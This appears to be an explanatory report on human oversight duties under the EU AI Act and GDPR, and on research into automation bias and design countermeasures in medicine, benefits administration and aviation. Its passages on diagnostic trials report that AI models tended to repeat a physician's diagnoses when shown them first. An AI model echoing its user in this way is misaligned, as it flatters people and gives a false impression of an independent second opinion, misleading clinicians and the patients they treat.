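According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately. They must also keep any system logs under their control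 for at least six months, and tell people when a system in an Annex III area makes or assists decisions about them.

Article 26 lets deployers decide how to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. It sets no minimum time per case and no limit on throughput targets. A court might find, with good reason, that two minutes without the record is not "the necessary support", but the text doesn't settle the point.

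The people who control the causes of automation bias often have no explicit duty to address it. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, training, workload, accountability, the social environment and the design of the interface among these causes. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload and much of the rest, but only the provider's duties mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should have a matching duty for the causes they control, because Article 26 makes sense only when read together with Article 14.

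A provider could partly close this gap by including a minimum review time in its instructions, which the deployer would have to follow. But the provider has a commercial reason not to, since software that needs ten minutes of human attention per case is harder to sell than software that needs two.

### Can anyone enforce awareness?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires that overseers be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. They argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, someone has to check whether the measures actually made overseers aware, although a provider could easily read the rule as requiring only a warning in the manual. If overseers still over-rely on the system, that could serve as evidence of a breach, for which the provider may face a substantial fine.

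Such a bias would be hard to prove. One wrong confirmation isn't enough, because careful people also make mistakes. Psychologists establish a bias from many decisions, usually in experiments, and recreating an agency's work as an experiment would probably be too slow and expensive for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers were told and check the time stamps of their decisions for signs of inattention.

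Showing that a decision was biased also requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring. A provider treats its software as fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. From ten candidates of each sex, the software selects three women and four men. The ratio is 75%, so the software fails the provider's test, but it would have passed if it had selected one more woman. An employer may reasonably conclude that the selection was fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind the overseer to the provider's statistic. Court cases are harder still, because only further legal proceedings can establish whether a judgment was correct.

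These objections are stronger against attempts to prove what went on in an overseer's mind than against a regulator who looks at working conditions. Logs of a reviewer confirming 200 flags at two-minute intervals without opening any records are good evidence that the oversight was not effective, even though they don't prove automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier also ask why the Act names only automation bias, since people sometimes distrust software that is more accurate than they are. A provider worried about fines might encourage overseers to reject too many of a system's outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people affected. They suggest the omission may reflect a choice to protect human autonomy even if this allows some human error. They would prefer technical standards that refer to current research on this and other biases. Testing each oversight arrangement for bias would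 be the most thorough option, but they doubt that lawmakers would require such expensive testing for every high-risk system.

### When the duties apply

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products under Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the wording of either article, but it allows the Commission to limit some requirements for regulated products, including Article 14, where other EU law gives at least equivalent protection.

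Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider has put even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The benefits agency's system would therefore have to comply by then, but a private bank's credit-scoring system might never have to if its design stays the same.

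The Omnibus also softened Article 4, on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that providers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to "support the development" of it, and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. This doesn't weaken the duty in Article 26 to appoint competent and trained overseers, but until December 2027 the literacy duty is the only one of the three that applies.

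A large part of the reason for the delay was that harmonised standards were not ready in time. These standards translate the Act's general requirements into technical ones, and a provider who follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk duties only once it had confirmed that standards and other tools were available. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, Parliament and the Council rejected this in favour of fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

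A European standard on human oversight is in draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists the draft's publication date as 7 August 2026 and the comment deadline as 7 October. DIN describes the standard as not specific to any sector and intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It may therefore help more with the design of the agency's software than with the reviewer's workload.

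The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26, but the Omnibus sets no specific deadline for issuing them. The draft guidelines it published in May 2026 cover which systems are high-risk and do not address what an overseer needs.

### When a signed decision still counts as automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies in the meantime. Article 22 gives people a legal right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The 2019 guidelines also include this right. Organisations could argue that a person's signature on a decision was enough to avoid Article 22.

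The Court of Justice of the European Union made that argument much harder to defend in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored how likely people were to repay, and lenders used the scores to decide on loans. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment, this holds even if the person at the bank has the formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. The Court considered the whole process of granting the loan, not just who made the final decision.

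Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an organisation could therefore fulfil Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities were more optimistic in a 2021 joint opinion, where they suggested that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the required level of human involvement remains unclear, and that an outsider can rarely prove that a person really made the decision.

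A reviewer can check every case carefully and still agree with nearly all of the software's flags. If the benefits software were right 99% of the time, a careful reviewer would confirm about 198 of 200 flags. But if 20 of the 200 flags were wrong, a reviewer who confirmed 198 would have let at least 18 wrong ones through. The agency can tell which is happening only by having someone check a sample of cases against the full records.

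As a precaution, the EDPS proposes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the process is automated and design the oversight accordingly. It stresses that its paper offers no legal interpretation. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool.

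## Automation bias: how people follow machines into error

The officers in Durham frequently followed their tool, which is not a fault in itself. Following a tool becomes automation bias when people rely on its output too readily and neglect contrary evidence or fail to look for it. The bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a nurse rushes a healthy patient to the resuscitation room because the triage aid raised an alarm. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning, as when a nurse leaves a grey, breathless patient in the waiting room.

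### What counts as automation bias

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that following a machine into error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was within the person's reach. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows the bias if there are visible discrepancies on the instruments, but not if there is no sign that anything is wrong. Evidence is out of reach if workload or poor design makes checking unreasonably difficult.

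By this test, the benefits reviewer with two minutes per case and no access to the claimant's record does not show automation bias when confirming the 20 wrong flags. Jovchevski and colleagues take the same view of Lavender, an Israeli military system that listed potential targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly approved some targets after a few seconds. On this view, if they had no time to check, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias.

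People may also follow a system they don't trust. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many respondents doubted that tools such as COMPAS, which scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, were particularly reliable. They still preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk. Warning them about automation bias would probably achieve very little.

Complacency, a closely related idea from research on monitoring, means that people detect fewer malfunctions when a system does the work than when they do it by hand. Jovchevski and colleagues think it overlaps with what they call weak automation bias, where the person never checks the output against the available evidence. In strong automation bias, the person sees contrary evidence but follows the system anyway. During the 2003 Iraq War, American Patriot missile crews had noticed that some displays were wrong but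 still acted on the system's threat classifications, shooting down a British and an American aircraft and killing three aircrew.

Relying on a better judge is different from both. Suppose the triage aid classifies 90% of patients correctly, a nurse working alone classifies 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. Only the aid will be right for 18% of all patients and only the nurse for 8%, so they will disagree on 26%. A nurse who knows nothing else about these patients and always sides with the aid will be right in 69% of the disagreements. This reliance is sensible until the nurse has a reason to think a particular patient is an exception, such as a pulse entered incorrectly.

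People can also err in the opposite direction, avoiding an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes even when it performs better than human judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) called this algorithm aversion. A nurse with this tendency would overrule the aid in most of those disagreements and be wrong more often than right.

### From cockpit experiments to an account based on attention

Research on the bias began with pilots. Mosier and colleagues (1992) staged an engine fire in a flight simulator, and an automated checklist advised the crew to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. A quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same error, so automation accounts for roughly 50 of the 75 percentage points.

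In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and others defined automation bias as errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning as a mental shortcut. Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested this with participants who knew that the automated aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that the other indicators were fully reliable. Some still followed the aid when it was wrong, which is called a commission error. These errors were only weakly related to believing that computers make better decisions, so the researchers concluded that people were mainly saving effort. In their earlier work, where participants could see the contrary information, such beliefs had strongly predicted compliance. Beliefs may therefore matter more when people already have the evidence, and effort may matter more when they have to look for it.

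Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained both complacency and automation bias as results of excessive trust. Someone who trusts a system pays less attention to checking it, especially when other tasks also need attention. They acknowledged that there was little evidence on what happens in a commission error, when a person follows a system's wrong advice despite contrary information. The person may take in that information but give it too little weight, or may look at it without really processing it.

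A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people doing a single task, such as looking for cancer in medical images or interpreting heart tracings, so competition between tasks can't be the whole explanation. In another study, Lyell and colleagues gave 120 final-year medical students a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no decision support, partly because students looked up less of the information that could have revealed the mistake.

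Parasuraman and Manzey also found that the bias tends to grow when a system recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis, and when it does not show its confidence in each case. The Allegheny tool meets both conditions at its extremes, where the screener sees a preselected decision and a label.

The supposed source of advice can also affect whether people follow it, but evidence is mixed on whether AI has more influence than a human expert. In a game studied by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), people decided whether to cooperate with a stranger. Among players who had judged the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% when advice labelled as AI encouraged it, while advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. But in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) cites an experiment in which the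 same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert.

### How researchers measure it

Measuring automation bias requires knowing how often people accept wrong advice, how often they accept correct advice, and how often they would have been right without advice.

For *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 68 health professionals, 59 of them nurses, 21 short written cases with an AI recommendation, which was deliberately wrong in 11. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and about 84% of the right ones. Accepting everything unread would have produced no gap, so the 34-point difference shows some ability to tell good advice from bad. On average, participants also reported less trust in the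 wrong recommendations, though they still accepted half of them.

The researchers did not ask participants for their own diagnosis first, so some of those who accepted wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images both with and without AI help. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert abandoned their own assessment for the AI's. This improved the estimate in 29 cases and worsened it in 38. Those 38 cases are 7% of all aided estimates, which is the reported rate of automation bias, and 57% of the 67 changes. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

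All these measures assume that people either accept advice or reject it. Choudhury and colleagues note that intensive care doctors sometimes accept part of a recommendation, reject another part or delay acting. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) that measures of trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to show when a system is useful to clinicians. A doctor who rejects a suggestion may still have learned from it.

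### Doctors who followed wrong advice

Two experiments from 2023 are still among the most often cited. In the first, which Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

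Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers were correct 81.3% and 24.8% of the time, and the most experienced 82.3% and 45.5%. Readers had advice in all of these readings, so the drop combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

The second experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, compared clinicians' accuracy with and without AI help. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) reports that 457 clinicians in 13 American states evaluated cases of acute respiratory failure, and that their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. This is much less than the fall in the mammography study, probably in part because a comparison with unaided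 accuracy leaves out the benefit of correct advice.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested 44 physicians recruited in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them had access to the model's unmodified suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

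Bihorac describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The suggested diagnosis was instead ALS, and it cited results from an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never received. The physicians therefore had both evidence against the diagnosis and a sign that the advice was unreliable.

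Physicians with accurate suggestions scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed suggestions scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. Only three of the six cases contained an error. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap in reasoning scores on the affected cases was about 23 points, compared with 11.6 overall. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the group with flawed suggestions may never have seen the errors.

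Training did not prevent the problem in this trial. As Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group, so we can't tell how much the training helped. There was also no unaided group, so part of the gap may be due to good advice improving the other physicians' performance.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors lose trust in a system once they see the results of following it, in two experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

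In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". Physicians treated 89% of the patients with that label but only 56% of the others, so they withheld an effective drug from many people who would have benefited. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

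In the second experiment the drug was useless, since 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. Physicians still gave it to 78% and 37% of the two groups, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 when the correct rating was 0. People come to believe in useless drugs without any AI when most patients recover anyway, so believing in the drug at all isn't automation bias. The label seems to have added the 20-point difference in ratings between the groups.

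The physicians' own treatment choices may have kept them from noticing that the AI's label was wrong. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 17 of the 30 others. At a 70% recovery rate in both groups, they would have seen about 19 treated patients recover in the first group and 12 in the second. Anyone who remembered the number of recoveries rather than the rate would conclude that the AI was right.

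Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been reasonable for participants to follow the AI's labels, since they knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the classification was experimental. Doctors also learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. This excuses the early decisions better than the final ratings, which participants gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiments also didn't include a group that received labels from a human, so the effect may be due to classification in general and not to AI.

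Experience offers some protection, but the evidence is mixed. It reduced automation bias in the mammography study, but Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an autism aid was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time, compared with 67% for fully trained clinicians. But with 21 clinicians and two aided cases each, these percentages imply that only about ten decisions involved wrong advice, four of them made by trainees.

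### Doctors who ignored good advice

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) found nearly the reverse in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant. The dermatologists gave a first rating, then saw the AI's and could revise their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate. It was wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

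In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, but the dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 (10%). In another 569, the first answer was right and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist gave up the right answer in 82 (14%). Dermatologists left 1,245 errors uncorrected by ignoring good advice, about 15 times the 82 they made by following bad advice. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%. It would have been 79% if they had copied the AI every time.

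The scoring somewhat overstates how stubborn the dermatologists were. It treated an answer near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved partway towards the AI could still count as having ignored it. Committing to a first answer may also have made them more reluctant to change it.

Choudhury and colleagues contrast these specialists with their own participants, nurses who accepted half of the wrong recommendations, and suggest that the difference may lie in the people and the task. Part of the difference comes from how reliance on the AI was measured. The dermatologists answered once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. When the AI was wrong, their final answers were wrong in 625 of 1,115 cases, or 56%. Judged on final answers alone, they would have looked at least as credulous as the nurses, but 543 of those 625 answers had already been wrong before the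 dermatologists saw any advice.

Doctors may also have ignored good advice in a trial of GPT-4 that Sánchez reviews. Physicians with access to the model scored 76% on complex written cases and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The investigators suggested that doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test this.

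### What simulated cases do to these figures

Errors are rare in many systems, so researchers who have only an hour or two to observe how people respond to wrong advice have to insert errors deliberately.

| Study | Share of wrong advice | Performance with wrong advice compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 (30%) | The same readers with right advice |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 (50%) | Other physicians with right advice |
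| Choudhury and colleagues | 11 of 21 (52%) | The same participants with right advice |
| Küper and colleagues | 5 of 24 (21%) | The same dermatologists' first answers |

A high rate of wrong suggestions exaggerates the overall harm. With 30% wrong, the inexperienced mammography readers would rate about 62% of images correctly. If only 5% were wrong and they responded to right and wrong suggestions as before, they would rate about 77% correctly. A hospital therefore can't use the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% to predict its own results.

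However, frequent errors can put people on their guard, so they may accept a rare error more readily than these experiments suggest. The evidence is inconclusive. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after each case whether the advice had been right, and trust declined over the 21 cases in one of their two series but not in the other. A high error rate can also be realistic. In an outside evaluation of Epic's sepsis model that Sánchez reviews, about 88% of alerts were false.

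Written cases also leave out the patient. A doctor at the bedside can ask another question or order a test, and has more reason to because someone may be harmed. But that doctor may also have a dozen other patients and little time to think. According to *Black Box Warning*, one study found that clinicians in practice accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. A quarter is lower than in most of the simulations, but still high enough to harm many patients.

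### How the bias defeats redundancy

Hospitals and agencies add a reviewer for redundancy, so that a second check catches what the first one misses. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that this relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. The second check also has to be independent of the first, just as two people verifying a biometric match have to work separately.

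Suppose a triage aid misses 10% of the patients in danger, and a nurse who assesses every patient independently misses 10% of those the aid missed. Only 1% of the patients in danger then go undetected. Now suppose the nurse accepts the aid's all-clear for 70% of the patients it missed and assesses the rest independently. The accepted all-clears account for 7% of the patients in danger. The nurse also misses a tenth of the remaining 3%, or 0.3%, so 7.3% go undetected.

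In general, if the aid misses a share *m*, the reviewer copies it in a share *c* of its misses, and an independent reviewer would miss a share *r* of them, the share that slips past both is

*m* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*].

As *c* approaches 1, the result approaches *m*, and the reviewer makes almost no difference. Hiring a more skilled nurse lowers *r*, but *r* affects only the cases that the nurse doesn't copy. With 70% copying, even a nurse who never made an independent mistake would let 7% through.

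An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews allows a rough estimate of *c*. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This makes *r* 29%, and the fall to 39% would be expected if *c* were about 45%, meaning that readers copied the AI in about 45% of its misses. If an AI missed 10% of cancers, the share that both it and the reader missed would then rise from 2.9% to 6.1%. These numbers are only illustrative, because the study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

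The formula measures how much a reviewer adds to the aid, not whether the aid is worth having. A biased reviewer with a good aid can still do better than people working without one. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, in which two people read each image.

An AI's opinion can also be influenced by the physician's. Bihorac cites a trial that varied whether physicians or an AI gave the first opinion on written cases. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them first, but the lists overlapped completely only 3% of the time when the AI answered first. Doctors may therefore mistake an AI's repetition of their own diagnoses for an independent second opinion.

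### Whether deference is wrong when the answer is right

Automation bias causes errors, and Jovchevski and colleagues argue that in high-stakes decisions, strong automation bias is also a moral failure. They start from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many hold that respect for human dignity requires a person to appreciate what is at stake for those who may die. This person must be able to justify the decision with reasons specific to the case, such as what is in a targeted building and who is inside. Someone who sees evidence against the system's output but follows the output anyway can say only that the system is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues think this person has not done the job the human was there to do, and that the resulting error is morally more troubling than the same error by a machine that someone had openly put in charge.

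Their examples mostly concern errors, but the argument also applies when the system is right. Suppose an officer notices signs that a proposed target is a clinic and approves the strike anyway because the software has a good record. The officer has failed the people inside even if the building turns out to be an arms store.

A second argument is that deferring to the system can undermine the operator's own autonomy. For example, a radiologist might judge a lung nodule suspicious because it has irregular edges and the patient has a long history of smoking, but discharge the patient because the system classified it as benign. The radiologist would be acting against their own belief. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this argument doesn't cover an operator who is unsure and trusts the system more than themselves. They argue that such an operator, if they keep deferring while the system's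 errors accumulate, may no longer be exercising the capacity to revise their beliefs.

One objection is that deferring to a reliable source can itself be an exercise of judgement. People often follow specialists whose advice they cannot check, and choosing whom to trust takes some skill. A reviewer of the paper raised a version of this objection, suggesting that the pathologists who abandoned their own estimates may have been unsure, and therefore reasonable to rely on the AI.

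Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether trust is excessive depends on how reliable the system is, not on how confident the user feels. They describe a loan officer who thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy but isn't confident, and defers to the system's unfavorable score. The officer knows that the system's data include too few people who, like this applicant, have irregular income. They say that if the decision turns out to be wrong, it was biased.

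The example is persuasive mainly because the officer has a specific reason to doubt this score. Without that reason, an unsure officer who followed a system with a good record would seem sensible. Judging the officer by whether the decision turned out wrong is also odd, since the officer had the same reason for doubt either way.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at something they can't check in reasonable time. They also allow that a person may follow the system after weighing the evidence, provided the decision remains their own. A system's record is part of that evidence, as the 69% in the triage example shows. Suppose two nurses notice the same slightly fast pulse and accept the aid's all-clear, one after considering how often the aid is right about such patients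 and the other without asking whether the pulse matters. Both would have the same accuracy in any of these experiments, but only the first would have a reason to give the patient's family.

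## Design measures against automation bias and how well they work

Most measures against automation bias try to get more overseers to ask whether the evidence in front of them matters. They change what the screen shows, when it shows it, or how an organisation arranges the work. A measure is useful only if people accept wrong advice less often without rejecting correct advice much more often.

In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI tools for clinicians and found that the tools improve decisions in some cases but not others, for reasons that are not always clear.

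### Explanations

An explanation shows what led to an output, such as the measurements behind an alarm. A nurse who sees that an alarm depends on a pulse of 190 may realize that a colleague meant to type 90. The explanation helps only if the nurse reads it and thinks about it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people rarely do this case by case, because it takes effort. Instead they form a general view of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that view.

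Explanations also have to be easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative design in AI conversations, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Checking for a mistyped pulse takes less effort than assessing the patient. But if the explanation is that the patient resembles earlier sepsis cases, the nurse would have to assess the patient from scratch to find out whether the resemblance means anything. The benefits reviewer could check "undeclared income in March" in seconds with the claimant's record, but could not check it without the record.

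A 2026 experiment suggests how explanations could backfire. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI's classification and could then change their answer. The researchers had altered the AI's input data so that it was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the classification. On average, each participant switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one for one car, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one for 0.6 cars.

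In a study by Matschak and colleagues, participants who found the AI more transparent adopted more of its wrong answers (a total coefficient of +0.173). They also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and in the study's statistical model both beliefs were associated with more wrong adoptions (+0.428 together). Apart from these beliefs, perceived transparency was associated with fewer wrong adoptions (−0.255).

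This is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems. Finding an AI transparent differs from receiving an explanation, and the correlation between receiving one and adopting wrong answers was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. Participants also rated the AI after finishing the task, so those who had followed it may have called it clear and competent to justify doing so. People who found it transparent also adopted more of its right answers (+0.174). People probably follow an AI more when they feel they understand it, whether or not it is right. Reading an explanation takes only seconds, so the main drawback is this extra trust.

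### Displayed confidence

A system that shows its confidence in each case lets people spend their time on the doubtful ones. Suppose 8 of the triage aid's 10 misses were among the 100 all-clears with the lowest confidence. At ten minutes each, a nurse could check those 100 in about 17 hours, compared with 137 hours for all 820. This works only if the aid's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong.

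Showing people an AI's confidence doesn't guarantee that they act on it. In one version of their experiment, Buçinca and colleagues displayed the AI's confidence whenever it was low, along with an explanation. People relied less on wrong suggestions when the design made them stop and think than when it only showed them explanations or confidence figures.

### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people stop and think. Doctors already use some without AI, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

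Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of presenting AI advice in a 2021 experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. Some saw the simulated AI's suggestion only if they clicked for it, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to give their own answer before they could see it and reconsider. The rest either saw the suggestion and explanation immediately or had no AI.

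When the AI was wrong, participants with a forcing design picked the right ingredient to remove 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the AI's suggestion immediately, according to a summary of Buçinca and colleagues' results. Forcing helped, but people still got most of these meals wrong, including some they would have got right without the AI. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was larger for people high in "need for cognition" (a liking for effortful thinking), which a hospital can't assume all its nurses have.

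Later results are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that partial explanations, which leave the user to work out the rest, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. But *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that partial solutions work better than no explanation but less well than complete solutions. It also cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce automation bias, particularly among participants low in need for cognition. An experiment on heart sounds also found no benefit from forcing.

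One possible reason for the difference is that forcing gives people a reason to use what they know but doesn't teach them anything new. Most people can recognise a starchy food or a misspelt word once they look properly, but nobody can see in the same way whether a patient will become violent.

Asking for the person's view first can also influence the AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The AI tended to repeat a physician's diagnoses, so physicians who had to commit to their own opinion first received a less independent one from the AI. They scored 82%, compared with 85% for those who saw the AI's opinion first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's opinion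 first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

The trial is only weak evidence against having physicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The AI alone scored 87%, so any design that made physicians follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores. The comparison also doesn't show how physicians handled wrong advice. A hospital can also prevent the AI from copying the physician's answer by having it record its own before it receives the physician's.

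Physicians who committed first spent 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who didn't, but this difference could be due to chance. It grew to 92 seconds when Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

Asking for a first view can take much more time where people don't normally assess every case. If the hospital asked the triage nurse for one only on patients who had set off an alarm, the nurse would know the aid's advice from being asked. The nurse would therefore have to assess all 1,000 patients, which takes 167 hours instead of 30. A 30-second wait before each result would add about eight hours, though the nurse could examine the patient in the meantime. Asking for a first view on only a random tenth of patients takes about 17 hours and also shows how well the nurse does without the aid.

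### Reflection machines

A reflection machine questions the user's reasoning instead of supplying an answer. Before a nurse sends a patient back to the waiting room, it might ask which finding counts most against that decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends similar prompts at high-stakes moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?"

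The trial by Everett and colleagues gives indirect support. The AI listed where it agreed and disagreed with the physician and criticised each diagnosis. Among physicians who answered alone before seeing this material, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But these physicians also saw the AI's own diagnoses, so the criticism may have contributed little to the improvement.

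Reflection machines are better suited to a few consequential decisions than to routine ones. Answering their questions takes time, and a benefits reviewer who saw the same question 200 times a shift would soon type the same reply each time.

### Training and workload limits

Training can teach people which errors a system tends to make and how to check for them. Training alone is unlikely to be enough, since the trained physicians in Pakistan still did worse when given flawed suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which interventions when doctors were making a decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about bias in advance.

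Practice may be more useful than warnings. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, which addresses Bainbridge's worry about lost skills. However, the organisation goes without the system's help on those cases.

To manage workload, a position paper recommends enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and sharing long or high-stakes oversight among several people, but it doesn't test these measures. Ten minutes' rest in every hour would reduce the benefits reviewer's output from 200 cases a shift to about 167. A reviewer who can't read the record in two minutes clearly needs more time, but more time may not be enough, since the pathology experts made errors by following the AI just as often without time pressure.

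### Making oversight bearable

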